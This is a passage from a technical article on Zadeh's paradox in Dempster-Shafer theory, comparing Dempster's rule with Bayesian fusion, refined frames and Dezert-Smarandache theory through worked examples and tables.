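The argument from equal reliability is weak, because equally reliable sources can supply unequal amounts of information. If one reliable laboratory excludes a disease and another finds it probable from a less specific test, the exclusion should prevail. The argument from partial knowledge is better, but it is an objection to the masses the doctors assign, not to Dempster's rule. A doctor who might be wrong about C should leave some mass on sets that include it.

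Doctor 2 quickly regains influence in that case. Suppose Doctor 1 gives A 0.57, "A or B" 0.38 and Θ 0.05, while Doctor 2 gives "A or B" 0.1, C 0.1 and Θ 0.8. If Doctor 2 instead gives C 0.8 and Θ 0.1, the combined mass on C rises from 0.006 to 0.167 and the mass on A falls from 0.567 to 0.475.

A hypothesis excluded by one source also stays excluded, whatever later sources report. Dezert and Smarandache give a case in which Source 1 assigns 0.4 to A and 0.6 to C, and Source 2 assigns 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B. Only A has positive mass from both, so Dempster's rule gives A a mass of 1, with K = 0.72. A third source then assigns 0.8 to B and 0.2 to C. This conflicts completely with the combined result, so the rule is undefined.

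More generally, Dezert and Smarandache point out in *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* that when all masses are on single hypotheses, the rule fails whenever every hypothesis gets zero mass from at least one source. One of their examples has three experts and four hypotheses. Expert 1 divides the mass between the first and third hypotheses, while Experts 2 and 3 divide it between the second and fourth in nearly the same proportions. The rule fails even though Experts 2 and 3 nearly agree, because Expert 1 has excluded both hypotheses they consider possible.

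Tchamova and Dezert see a contradiction in such cases, because each source would have access to an absolute truth and the two truths would exclude each other. They conclude that an interpretation that lets a source exclude hypotheses absolutely cannot be right. A defender of the rule can agree that the two sources cannot both be right but conclude instead that at least one of the mass functions is wrong. Probability theory also gives no answer when someone conditions on an event of probability zero. An undefined result at least alerts the analyst to a faulty input. In Zadeh's example the input may be just as faulty, but the rule returns an ordinary-looking result in which one diagnosis is certain.

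### Haenni's defence and the meaning of zero

Rolf Haenni, then at the University of Bern, defended the rule at a conference in 2005. He argued that the fault in Zadeh's example lies in how people model the situation. Dezert and Smarandache report his arguments in detail and answer each of them.

Haenni first suggested that the three diseases need not exclude each other, since a patient can have more than one of them. Dezert and Smarandache reply that Zadeh assumed the diseases were exclusive, and that the same counterintuitive result arises with hypotheses that cannot overlap. For example, the two sources might report on whether an unknown number leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 when divided by 3. Dropping the exclusiveness assumption may therefore be right in the medical case, but it cannot resolve Zadeh's example in general.

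Haenni also pointed out that the doctors' masses are ordinary probability distributions. Dezert and Smarandache then offered him an example with a mass on a pair of hypotheses. Source 1 assigns 0.99 to A and 0.01 to "C or D", and Source 2 assigns 0.99 to B and 0.01 to "C or D". Dempster's rule gives "C or D" a mass of 1. Haenni answered that Source 1 excludes B and Source 2 excludes A, so only "C or D" remains. Dezert and Smarandache say that the same mistaken reasoning could justify Zadeh's result, and that Haenni confuses objective probabilities with the subjective ones that experts supply.

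Haenni is right about the zeros, because a plausibility of 0 means that all of a source's evidence counts against the hypothesis. An expert who writes 0 but would change their mind after hearing a colleague has not reported their belief correctly. Dezert and Smarandache have the stronger argument about practice, because people who fill in a table of percentages often write 0 for "negligible" or "I did not consider it". Those meanings call for a small mass on Θ, and the rule gives a very different answer if nobody asks what the expert meant and the 0 is left in.

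Haenni also proposed discounting both doctors by 20%, which moves a fifth of each doctor's mass to Θ. Dezert and Smarandache ask why 20% and not 15% or 22%. They add that disagreement does not prove unreliability. A mathematics professor may call a student very good while an English professor calls the same student very bad, and both may be right. But these professors have answered different questions, so their reports should not be combined on one frame by any rule.

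The idea that sources are only partly reliable does not depend on a particular percentage. Haenni and Hartmann (2005) studied how to combine reports from partially reliable witnesses, experts, sensors and measuring instruments. They remark that testimonies are very often in total conflict, and that possible unreliability explains why they do not fully confirm each other. From this point of view, a conflict like the one between Zadeh's two doctors is common, and the assumption that both are infallible is unusual.

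### The same doctors in a Bayesian calculation

Bayes' rule gives the same answer as Dempster's rule if the doctors' numbers are posterior probabilities, both doctors started from a uniform prior, and their findings are independent given the disease. The calculation multiplies the two probabilities for each disease, then rescales the products to sum to 1. Tumour gets 0.99 × 0, concussion gets 0 × 0.99, and meningitis gets 0.01 × 0.01, so after rescaling meningitis has probability 1. Someone who rejects Dempster's rule because of this example alone must also reject an ordinary Bayesian calculation.

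A Bayesian would blame the zeros, because no later evidence can raise a probability of 0. Suppose instead that each doctor gives the other's diagnosis a small probability, taken from the 0.99. The combined probabilities are then:

| Probability that each doctor gives the other's diagnosis | Tumour | Concussion | Meningitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.835 |
| 0.0001 | 0.332 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
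| 0.001 | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.048 |
| 0.01 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.005 |

Meningitis is the most probable diagnosis only if each doctor considers the other's diagnosis less likely than about one in 10,000. If they put it at one in 1,000, the probability of meningitis is only 0.048. Dempster's rule gives the same figures, so the rule is not at fault for favouring meningitis if the doctors really are that sure. But the result depends on the difference between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, which few doctors could distinguish in their own judgement.

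*Why Dempster's Fusion Rule is not a Generalization of Bayes Fusion Rule* finds that Dempster's rule and Bayesian fusion agree only when the masses are on single hypotheses and the prior is uniform or vacuous. With any other prior, multiplying two posteriors that both include it counts it twice. Bayesian fusion corrects this by dividing the product by the prior once, but Dempster's rule has no such step.

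Suppose that the prior probability is 0.01 for meningitis and 0.495 each for tumour and concussion. After examining the patient, Doctor 1 assigns 0.989 to tumour, 0.01 to meningitis and 0.001 to concussion, and Doctor 2 assigns the same figures with tumour and concussion exchanged. Both doctors' findings leave the probability of meningitis unchanged, but Doctor 1's nearly rule out concussion and Doctor 2's nearly rule out a tumour. Bayesian combination of the two reports gives meningitis a probability of 0.714, and tumour and concussion 0.143 each.

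This undermines the intuition behind Zadeh's example. Two experts can both think a disease very unlikely even though their combined evidence for it is good, because each has excluded a different rival diagnosis. It also exposes a weakness in Dempster's rule when people use it to combine final opinions. The rule returns 0.048 when applied to the two doctors' posteriors. It returns 0.714, in agreement with Bayes' rule, when applied to the prior and each doctor's findings as three separate sources.

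Whether Dempster's rule and Bayes' rule agree can depend on what a source's numbers already include, which may be why researchers still disagree about how the two rules are related. Xu, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Make evidence theory probabilistic again*, present a proof that Dempster's rule is inherently probabilistic and extends Bayes' rule. But *A Case of Combination of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* describes two conflicting bodies of evidence for which the combined masses differ from the probabilities given by the law of total probability.

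### Is normalisation to blame?

Zadeh himself suspected that the problem lay in normalisation, the division by 1 − K. In *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, first presented in 1986, Zadeh and Ralescu (2013) say its validity is open to question, particularly for probability distributions. More recently, in *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox*, Bychkova, Bychkov and Lytvynchuk (2025) describe the example as a critical failure of the way the theory resolves conflict, and argue that analysts should report K as a warning instead of using it to rescale.

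Normalisation hides how little support the answer has, because someone who sees only a mass of 1 on meningitis cannot know that it comes from a product of 0.0001. But it does not change which disease has the most mass. Tumour and concussion already have a mass of 0 before the division, and dividing all the masses by the same number leaves their ratios unchanged. *Evidence as Opinions of Experts* (2013) calls normalisation "essentially irrelevant" because, in a series of combinations, the analyst can combine everything without normalising and rescale once at the end.

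Bychkova and colleagues propose a replacement from possibility theory, which gives every hypothesis a degree of possibility and requires at least one to have degree 1. To combine two sources, they give each hypothesis the smaller of its two degrees. For Zadeh's example they report a possibility of 1 for each doctor's leading diagnosis and 0.01 for the shared one, which would preserve the disagreement.

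Their rule does not give those numbers. Doctor 2 considers a tumour impossible, so the smaller of the two degrees for a tumour is 0. The smaller degree for concussion is also 0, and only meningitis keeps a positive degree, 0.01. Some hypothesis must have degree 1, so the degrees would have to be rescaled, and meningitis would again end up with 1. Taking the larger degree gives the reported numbers, but this assumes that at least one doctor is right, not that both are. The zeros cause the same outcome in possibility theory as in Dempster-Shafer theory, as long as the analyst trusts both doctors.

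### Zadeh and Ralescu's test for combining evidence

Zadeh and Ralescu also propose a test of whether two mass functions can be combined at all. It relies on a picture that Zadeh (1986), in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, borrowed from databases. Imagine a table of employees that records each age only as a range:

| Employee | Age |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22 to 26 |
| 2 | 20 to 22 |
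| 3 | 30 to 35 |
| 4 | 20 to 22 |
| 5 | 28 to 30 |

A summary of the table is a mass function that assigns 2/5 to the range 20 to 22 and 1/5 to each of the other ranges. Employees 2 and 4 are certainly between 20 and 25 years old, and employee 1 may be. The belief that a randomly chosen employee is in this age range is therefore 2/5, and the plausibility is 3/5. Many different tables have the same summary, and Zadeh calls each of them a parent relation.

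A second source adds a second column of age ranges for the same employees. Each employee's combined entry is the overlap of the two ranges. If the ranges do not overlap, the entry is empty, which is impossible because every employee has an age. Zadeh and Ralescu call a table without empty overlaps conflict-free. They hold that two mass functions can be combined only if they summarize the two columns of at least one conflict-free table.

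Zadeh's doctors fail this test. Out of 100 patients, Doctor 1's column would contain 99 tumours, and no entry in Doctor 2's column is compatible with a tumour. Two sources always fail the test if one has a focal set that is disjoint from every focal set of the other. They can also fail when there is no such set. Zadeh and Ralescu give an example with two disjoint sets, A and B. One source assigns them 2/3 and 1/3, and the other assigns them 1/3 and 2/3. With three individuals, the first column contains A twice and the second contains it only once, so at least one row must conflict.

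Two probability distributions pass the test only if they are identical, because every row must contain the same single hypothesis in both columns. Such a test would rule out most combinations of expert probabilities.

The test is more lenient with larger focal sets. The two doctors in Deng and Deng's flu example pass it, even though K = 0.31. For ten patients, Doctor 1's column has seven entries of flu, two of "pneumonia or upper respiratory infection" and one of "any of the three". Doctor 2's has five entries of flu, three of pneumonia and two of "any of the three". The only conflict-free arrangement puts Doctor 2's three pneumonia entries next to Doctor 1's three entries that are not flu. The overlaps give seven patients with flu and three with pneumonia, whereas Dempster's rule gives flu 0.783 and pneumonia 0.130.

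The two results differ because the conflict-free table matches one doctor's entries to the other's, while Dempster's rule pairs them at random, and some of the random pairs conflict. Unlike the rule, the test checks whether both summaries could describe the same group of people, which does not depend on whether the two sources made their errors independently.

### Yen's answer

*Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Yen, 2013; first presented in 1987) changes what the masses describe and restates Zadeh's conjecture in terms of probability. Two mass functions that describe the same population cannot be combined if no probability distribution lies between the belief and plausibility bounds of both. In the flu example, exactly one distribution does, with 0.7 for flu and 0.3 for pneumonia. For Zadeh's doctors, none does, since the probability of a tumour cannot be both 0.99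 and 0.

Yen then argues that each mass function in Dempster-Shafer theory describes only the cases in which a particular piece of evidence is present, not the whole population. In his version of the employee table, one mass function summarises the ages in the accounting department and another summarises the ages of employees in California. Their combination describes the accountants in California. The two groups need to share only some members, so most rows need just one age range.

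He proves that a conflict-free table exists whenever at least one focal set of the first source overlaps one of the second. To build it, he puts a few individuals with the overlapping pair into both groups and each of the others into only one. This condition is equivalent to K < 1, so the table exists whenever Dempster's rule gives an answer. If K = 1, the two pieces of evidence can never occur together.

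The construction needs 199 patients when applied to Zadeh's doctors. Of the 100 with the findings Doctor 1 saw, 99 have a tumour and one has meningitis. Of the 100 with the findings Doctor 2 saw, 99 have a concussion and one has meningitis. The groups share one patient, who has meningitis. Zadeh's patient has both sets of findings, so in this population Dempster's rule correctly returns certainty of meningitis.

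Yen's theorem shows that Zadeh's condition does not prevent the use of Dempster's rule, but it does not show that the rule's numbers are right. The condition requires only that a conflict-free table exist, and other populations with the same two summaries may give different results for the shared group. Yen acknowledges that any combination needs further assumptions, such as conditional independence, and leaves aside those of the original rule. He also takes the zeros literally. If one patient in a thousand with Doctor 1's findings had a concussion, and one in a thousand with Doctor 2's had a tumour, the shared group could include those patients, and meningitis would no longer be certain.

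### The Z-box experiment

In a 2015 conference paper, *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, Dezert, Tchamova and Han tried to settle the matter with a circuit designed to combine two sets of masses physically. It has a 6-volt battery, three light-emitting diodes (LEDs) labelled A, B and C, and two branches that can each send current through them. Each branch stands for a doctor, and its switches and adjustable resistors determine how much current each LED receives. The frame consists of the three possible answers to the question of which LED shines brightest.

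The experiment uses masses of 0.9 and 0.1. With only the first branch connected, LED A receives 32.5 milliamperes, B receives none and C receives 3.6. Dividing these currents by their total of 36.1 gives 0.9, 0 and 0.1, which is the first doctor's opinion. The second branch alone gives 0, 0.9 and 0.1. The last step is to connect both branches at once.

| | LED A | LED B | LED C |
|---|---|---|---|
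| Branch 1, current in mA | 32.5 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Branch 2, current in mA | 0 | 32.5 | 3.6 |
| Both branches, current in mA | 32.5 | 32.5 | 6.9 |
| Both branches, share of the total | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Dempster's rule | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Dezert and colleagues conclude that nature combines the sources differently from Dempster's rule, and that the result supports Zadeh's intuition. They note that the result matches a simple average of the two inputs and is close to the output of a combination rule from Dezert-Smarandache theory.

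The circuit averages because two branches that feed the same LED add their currents. Since the branches carry equal total currents, each LED's combined share is the mean of its two shares. This would happen with any pair of inputs, so the circuit could not have agreed with Dempster's rule on Zadeh's example. Most people also expect independent pieces of evidence that agree to strengthen a conclusion, and the circuit cannot reproduce this. If both branches give LED A a share of 0.6, the combined share is still 0.6, however many more branches agree.

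The shares of current are also not degrees of belief about the frame. When only the first branch is on, LED A certainly shines most strongly, so the mass on A should be 1, not 0.9. When both are on, A and B are equally bright, so the question has no single answer. A doctor's zero excludes a disease, but an open switch only means that a branch sends no current to an LED. More fundamentally, the branches produce the light they supposedly report on, whereas doctors do not cause the disease they diagnose, and a second opinion does not change it.

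The experiment is also less physical than its title suggests, because the combined currents come from a circuit simulation in MicroSim DesignLab. This matters little, since a real circuit would add the currents too.

Another device, a pair of coloured filters placed one behind the other, would have supported Dempster's rule. Equal amounts of red, green and blue light shine on the first filter, which passes 99% of the red, 1% of the green and no blue. The second passes 99% of the blue, 1% of the green and no red. One part in 10,000 of the green light gets through both filters, and all the light that emerges is green. Dezert and colleagues say that choosing a meaning for the masses is not their concern, but that choice determines whether the circuit or the pair of filters is the right model of the two doctors.

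## Hypotheses that overlap, and how a finer frame removes the problem

Haenni suggested that Zadeh's patient might have more than one of the three diseases (tumour, meningitis and concussion). A frame that lists them as exclusive answers cannot represent such a patient. If two doctors each correctly report a different disease, Dempster's rule treats their reports as conflicting.

The rule does so because any two different labels in a list have an empty intersection. Deng and Deng include this condition in the definition of a frame, requiring Hᵢ ∩ Hⱼ = ∅ for any two different hypotheses. Anyone who applies the rule to a list of labels accepts this condition, even if two of the labels can be true at once.

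Exclusiveness also changes what a source's report means. In an exclusive frame, mass on "tumour" supports the claim "a tumour and neither of the other two diseases", even if the doctor never looked for them.

### How labels come to overlap

Some hypotheses can be true together. Besides diseases, Denoeux, Younes and Abdallah (2010), in *Representing uncertainty on set-valued variables using belief functions*, mention the faults in a machine, the topics of a text and the languages a person speaks. In such cases a list like {English, French} can mean "one of these" or "all of these", a distinction they credit to the computer scientist Ronald Yager. If two correct reports both mean "one of these", the answer is in the intersection of their lists. If they mean "all of these", the reports "speaks English" and "speaks French" combine to {English, French}, the union of the two lists. Dempster's rule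 always takes the intersection, so applying it to lists of the second kind produces conflict where there is none.

Other labels are nested or adjacent. Deng and Deng give the grades "Very Good", "Good" and "Fair". In ordinary speech very good work is also good, and an assessor could reasonably call borderline work either good or fair. Penguins and birds are nested too, so a rule about whether birds fly and a rule about whether penguins fly have different subjects. *A Model for Non-Monotonic Reasoning Using Dempster's Rule* (2013) finds the frame {flies, does not fly} too coarse for such a pair of rules and replaces it with four kinds of bird: flying penguins, non-flying penguins, other flying birds and other non-flying birds.

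Vague labels have no agreed boundary. Smarandache and Dezert (2006), in *An Introduction to the DSm Theory*, point out that what one person considers good another may consider bad. Dempster's rule can therefore treat two assessors as conflicting when they hold the same opinion but choose different words, or as agreeing when they hold different opinions but choose the same word.

### High, Medium and a scale from 0 to 10

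Deng and Deng show the failure in its simplest form. A local government plans a hydropower station, and two groups of experts independently assess the damage to the environment as Low, Medium or High. One group answers High and the other answers Medium, both without reservation:

m₁(High) = 1, m₂(Medium) = 1

The two reports conflict completely (K = 1), so Dempster's rule gives no result. It would also give none if the groups had answered High and Low, although High and Medium are much closer.

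A finer frame repairs this. Suppose the groups can score the damage in whole numbers from 0 to 10 and define their words as ranges: High covers 6 to 10, Medium covers 4 to 7, and Low covers 0 to 4. The scores exclude each other, because the damage has exactly one score, and the words are now sets of scores. High and Medium intersect in {6, 7}, which receives the whole mass. K is 0, and the combined report is that the damage is at the upper end of Medium and the lower end of High.

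The coarse frame also distorts reports that leave some room for doubt. Let the first group put 0.8 on High and the second 0.7 on Medium, with the rest on the whole frame:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Combined, exclusive labels | Combined, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | | | 0.56 | 0 |
| Belief in High | 0.8 | 0 | 0.545 | 0.80 |
| Belief in Medium | 0 | 0.7 | 0.318 | 0.70 |
| Belief in a score of 6 or 7 | 0 | 0 | cannot be expressed | 0.56 |

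Exclusive labels make each group's report count against the other's. Using scores instead keeps both beliefs at their original values and gives the overlap between the hypotheses a belief of 0.56, which neither group supplied alone.

Real disagreement still produces conflict on the scale. If a third group answers Low without reservation, its range overlaps with Medium at the score 4 but not with High. Combining that range with {6, 7} gives K = 1, because no score fits all three words, even though each neighbouring pair is compatible.

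The groups themselves have to supply the ranges, which may differ between groups. If one group starts High at 6 and another at 7, the analyst translates each report with that group's range. A group that cannot give a firm boundary can give probabilities for several. Suppose High starts at 6 with probability 0.5, at 7 with 0.3 and at 8 with 0.2. In Dempster's construction these are three states of the source, and each corresponds to a different set of scores. Combining them with Medium, still 4 to 7, gives {6, 7} a mass of 0.5 and {7} a mass of 0.3. The remaining 0.2 is conflict, because a High that starts at 8 shares no scores with Medium. Rescaling the other two masses gives 0.625 and 0.375.

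This method treats a vague boundary as an uncertain one, so it needs probabilities for where the boundary lies. Smarandache and Dezert claim that vague concepts such as tallness have no precise refinement, and they built their own theory on that premise.

### What makes a frame finer

*Visions of a generalized probability theory* (2018) defines a *refining* as a map from each hypothesis in a coarse frame to a set of hypotheses in a finer one, where the sets don't overlap and together cover the finer frame. Splitting "upper respiratory infection" into two varieties is a refining.

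When the frame is refined, each coarse hypothesis is replaced by a block of finer ones, and the mass on a coarse set moves to the union of its blocks. *Metaprobability and Dempster-Shafer in Evidential Reasoning* (2013) calls this operation vacuous extension. It adds no information, because every proposition that the coarse frame could express keeps its belief and plausibility, and the mass isn't divided among the hypotheses within a block.

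A list of overlapping labels is not a proper frame, and by this definition it cannot be refined, because the blocks for High and Medium would share the scores 6 and 7. But each label and its negation do form a proper frame, because they exclude each other. "High" and "not High" become the scores 6 to 10 and 0 to 5, while "Medium" and "not Medium" become 4 to 7 and the remaining scores. The 0 to 10 scale refines both frames, so it is called a common refinement. In Shafer's theory, any two frames in a family of compatible frames have a common refinement. When sources report on different frames, Wilson recommends expressing all the reports on a common refinement before combining them.

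For diseases, the common refinement of the yes-or-no questions is the list of all possible combinations of diseases. Each patient has exactly one combination, so the combinations are mutually exclusive even though the diseases are not.

### Zadeh's doctors when diseases can occur together

If the patient has at least one of the three diseases, there are seven combinations: T alone, M alone, C alone, T with M, T with C, M with C, and all three. The report "tumour" now points to the four combinations that include a tumour, and the other two reports work in the same way. The doctors' masses stay as Zadeh gave them:

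| | Doctor 2: C, 0.99 | Doctor 2: M, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1: T, 0.99 | T and C, 0.9801 | T and M, 0.0099 |
| Doctor 1: M, 0.01 | M and C, 0.0099 | M, 0.0001 |

Every cell contains at least one combination, so K = 0 and no rescaling is needed. The four products are the same as in Zadeh's original table, but the three that were assigned to the empty set now support pairs of diseases. Belief in a tumour is 0.99, as Doctor 1 reported, and belief in a concussion is 0.99, as Doctor 2 reported. Meningitis, which was certain in the original frame, now has belief 0.0099 + 0.0099 + 0.0001 = 0.0199.

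The plausibility of meningitis, however, is 1. A patient with all three diseases is compatible with every cell of the table, because a report of "tumour" no longer counts against the other diseases. The mass of 0.9801 on "T and C" covers two combinations, one with meningitis and one without, and the pignistic transformation gives half to each. This brings the pignistic probability of meningitis to 0.51. The combined reports thus seem to support betting on meningitis at about even odds, although each doctor gave it only one chance in a hundred.

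The finer frame has removed the false conflict, but it has also removed evidence that the doctors probably meant to give. Zadeh's numbers sum to 1 over single diseases, as they would if each doctor were choosing between alternatives. If the diseases were separate questions, a doctor could give 0.99 to one and 0.9 to another. Doctor 1 may have meant "a tumour rather than meningitis" and have had no opinion about concussion. Doctor 2 may have meant "a concussion rather than meningitis", with no opinion about a tumour. The list of combinations can express these reports too. Doctor 1 then has 0.99 on "T without M" and 0.01 on "M without T", and Doctor 2 has 0.99 on "C without M" and 0.01 on "M without C". The products are:

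- "T and C, without M": 0.9801
- "M alone": 0.0001
- the empty set: 0.0099 + 0.0099 = 0.0198

Dempster's rule now gives "T and C, without M" a mass of 0.9999. The three interpretations differ widely:

| What Doctor 1 means by "tumour" | K | Main result | Bel(M) | Pl(M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tumour and no other disease | 0.9999 | M alone, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A tumour, perhaps with other diseases | 0 | T and C, 0.9801 | 0.0199 | 1 |
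| A tumour and no meningitis, concussion left open | 0.0198 | T and C without M, 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

All three interpretations use the same numbers, the same seven combinations and the same rule. The first reproduces Zadeh's result on the finer frame, so the frame alone does not remove the problem. Someone still has to ask the doctors what they meant to exclude. The third interpretation fits both doctors' numbers and gives the answer most people would expect, but only because a tumour and a concussion can occur together. This solution does not work for Dezert and Smarandache's example of a remainder after division by 3.

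The R Project's *Zadeh Example* also assumes that neither doctor considered the other's diagnosis, but it keeps the diseases exclusive. It gives each doctor a frame of two diseases and assumes that at least one doctor is right. With meningitis as the shared diagnosis, the result is "T or C" 0.9801, "T or M" 0.0099, "M or C" 0.0099 and M 0.0001. These are the same masses as in the table of products, with "or" in place of "and". Meningitis has belief 0.0001 and plausibility 0.0199. The patient has a tumour or a concussion, but the doctors' reports don't show which. This conclusion is weaker than "both", but it is better if the diseases really exclude each other.

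False conflict also affects less extreme cases. In Deng and Deng's flu example, K was 0.31 on the exclusive frame. If flu (F), pneumonia (B) and upper respiratory infection (U) can occur together, the two empty cells fill up. The 0.21 goes to "F and B", and the 0.10 goes to "F together with B or U". The beliefs change as follows:

| | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Combined, exclusive | Combined, can occur together |
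|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in flu | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.783 | 0.85 |
| Belief in pneumonia | 0 | 0.3 | 0.130 | 0.30 |

The exclusive frame more than halves Doctor 2's belief in pneumonia, only because Doctor 1 found flu. A reader would not notice the error from the combined masses, since flu has the highest belief in both frames and a K of 0.31 is unremarkable. For a doctor deciding whether to prescribe antibiotics, this error could matter more than the one in Zadeh's example, which is too strange to go unnoticed.

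### Why overlapping labels add no expressive power

Several later theories put mass directly on overlapping labels and on expressions such as "High and Medium", without building a finer frame. Cholvy (2012), in *Non-exclusive hypotheses in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, showed that such theories can be rewritten in standard Dempster-Shafer theory. Their notation is more compact but no more expressive.

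A Venn diagram shows why. If each label is a circle and the circles overlap in every possible way, two circles enclose three regions and three circles enclose seven. Every enclosed point lies in exactly one region, so the regions exclude each other and form a proper frame. For three diseases, the regions are the seven possible combinations of one or more diseases.

The translation then takes three steps:

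1. Replace each label by the set of regions inside its circle. High becomes {High only, High and Medium}, and Medium becomes {Medium only, High and Medium}.
2. Replace "and" by intersection and "or" by union. Every expression built from the labels becomes a set of regions, and its mass moves to that set.
3. Combine with the conjunctive rule. The overlap of two expressions translates into the overlap of their sets of regions, so every product lands in the corresponding place.

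In the hydropower example, the mass of 1 goes to the region "High and Medium", just as it does when Deng and Deng allow the labels to overlap. The argument uses only the logic of "and" and "or", so it doesn't depend on where High begins on a scale. The score ranges add information about where the region lies. If some labels do exclude each other, the analyst deletes the regions where they would overlap. Cholvy's result also covers rules other than the conjunctive one, because any rule on overlapping labels has a counterpart on the regions. Daniel (2007) had already stated a parallel conclusion about the DSm approach in *The DSm Approach as a Special Case of the Dempster-Shafer Theory*.

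Some sets of regions can't be translated back into expressions that use only "and" and "or". Two labels have three regions and therefore eight sets of regions, counting the empty set, but "and" and "or" produce only five expressions: nothing, "A and B", A, B, and "A or B". The other three sets are "only A", "only B" and "exactly one of the two". For three labels, the expressions cover 19 of 128 sets. In both cases, expressing the missing sets requires "not". *A Class of DSm Conditional Rules* (2009) describes an extension that also allows "not", and its expressions form a Boolean algebra, like the subsets of an ordinary frame.

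In Zadeh's example of the doctors, the report "a tumour and no meningitis" contains a "not", so it cannot be written with "and" and "or" alone. The finer frame can express it without any addition to the standard theory.

### What the finer frame costs

The number of regions doubles, roughly, with every label. With n labels that can overlap freely there are 2ⁿ − 1 regions, and mass can go to any set of them:

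| Overlapping labels | Regions | Sets of regions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 31 | 2,147,483,648 |

Smarandache and Dezert use these counts to argue for working with the labels directly. But they also observe that sources usually put mass on only a few sets, so nobody has to generate or store the rest. This is also true of the finer frame. Zadeh's doctors have two focal sets each, so combining their reports takes four products on any frame. With five labels, a computer can store a focal set as 31 bits, one for each region, and intersect two sets in a single operation.

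Ordered labels need even fewer regions. If each label is a range on one scale, n labels have 2n end points, which divide the scale into at most 2n − 1 regions. Low, Medium and High need five: 0 to 3, 4, 5, 6 to 7, and 8 to 10. Deng and Deng's five grades, from "Very Good" to "Very Bad", need at most nine regions and 512 sets, rather than two billion. The extra computation for overlapping grades is therefore a weak reason to abandon the standard theory.

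Diagnosing diseases can require a very large frame. Gordon and Shortliffe, in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, considered the theory for MYCIN, a program that diagnosed bacterial infections, and for systems like INTERNIST, which covered about 600 diseases. A frame of all combinations of 600 diseases has 2⁶⁰⁰ members, a number with 181 digits, and 2 to the power of 2⁶⁰⁰ subsets. They call the implications for computing "harrowing", although they add that evidence may bear on only a small part of this frame.

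They consider it more reasonable to divide the diseases into groups whose members exclude each other, and to give each group its own frame. MYCIN already did something similar for patients with several infecting organisms. It opened a separate record for each organism and tried to identify it. Each organism has only one correct identity, so the frame is exclusive. Allergies did not fit this scheme, because a patient can be allergic to both penicillin and ampicillin. MYCIN usually asked the user about each allergy and took the answer as true or false, so it seldom had partial evidence to combine.

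Separate frames lose any evidence that links the hypotheses. In the flu example, Doctor 1 puts 0.2 on "pneumonia or upper respiratory infection". If each disease has its own yes-or-no frame, this 0.2 supports neither disease alone, so it becomes ignorance in both frames.

Denoeux and colleagues propose a compromise for variables with several true values. They keep the combinations but allow mass only on sets of the form "all of these labels are present, and none of those". Each label is then present, absent or left open, so K labels give 3ᴷ such sets, plus the empty set. Five labels give 244 sets, compared with about 4.3 billion subsets of the full frame. The 4.3 billion is twice the number in the table because the frame here includes the combination in which no label applies. The intersection of two allowed sets is also allowed, so the conjunctive rule still works.

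In one example, Bernard speaks one or more of Dutch, English and French. He is Belgian, and language statistics give 0.27 to "Dutch but not French", 0.29 to "French but not Dutch", 0.34 to "both" and 0.1 to no information, to allow for inaccuracy. He also studied in Canada, which gives 0.7 to English, 0.15 to French and 0.15 to no information. On an exclusive frame of three languages, "both" would be impossible, and English would conflict with everything the first source reports about Dutch and French. If the frame consists of combinations of languages instead, the only conflict is between "Dutch but not French" and the second source's mass on French, so K is 0.15 × 0.27 = 0.04. After rescaling, the most plausible combination is all three languages, at 0.459, followed by English and French without Dutch, at 0.406.

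Under this restriction, "or" can no longer be represented exactly. The smallest permitted set that contains both "Dutch but not French" and "French but not Dutch" allows any combination of the two languages, so "exactly one of the two" becomes no information. Doctor 1's "pneumonia or upper respiratory infection" becomes ignorance in the same way. The pignistic probability is also not defined on this family of sets, which is why Denoeux and colleagues choose the most plausible combination. Their method works better for Zadeh's doctors, whose reports all say that certain diseases are present or absent, than for the doctors in the flu example.

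## Dezert-Smarandache theory and masses on overlapping hypotheses

A finer frame has to contain every possible overlap between the labels as a separate element. In the early 2000s, Jean Dezert, of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and Florentin Smarandache, a mathematician at the University of New Mexico, developed Dezert-Smarandache theory (DSmT) to avoid this refinement. DSmT keeps the overlapping labels and lets sources assign mass directly to expressions such as "High and Medium".

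Smarandache and Dezert (2004), in *Advances and Applications of DSmT for Information Fusion*, reject three conditions of Dempster-Shafer theory: the exclusive frame, the principle that every proposition has a complement, and Dempster's rule with its rescaling. They keep exhaustiveness, because an analyst can always add an element to the frame to cover whatever it leaves out. Their masses still sum to 1, but Smarandache (2026), in *Introduction of Over/Under/Off Masses*, drops that condition. Over masses can total more than 1, under masses can be negative, and off masses allow both. He leaves justifying these masses within the theory of belief functions to future work.

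### The hyper-power set

The masses of DSmT sit on the hyper-power set, which three rules generate:

1. The empty set and every hypothesis in the frame belong to it.
2. If X and Y belong to it, so do "X and Y" and "X or Y".
3. Nothing else belongs to it.

For two hypotheses, these are the five expressions from the Venn diagram: ∅, "A and B", A, B, and "A or B". The ordinary list of subsets contains all of these except "A and B".

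For three hypotheses A, B and C, the hyper-power set has 19 elements. They include the empty set, the three hypotheses, the three pairs joined by "and", the three pairs joined by "or", and all three hypotheses joined by "and" or by "or". Three more have the form "(A or B) and C", and three have the form "(A and B) or C". The last is "at least two of the three".

| Hypotheses | Ordinary subsets | Hyper-power set | Memory to store it |
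|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 bytes |
| 3 | 8 | 19 | 18 bytes |
| 4 | 16 | 167 | 0.32 kilobytes |
| 5 | 32 | 7,580 | 30 kilobytes |
| 6 | 64 | 7,828,353 | 59 megabytes |
| 7 | 128 | about 2.4 trillion | about 36,000 gigabytes |

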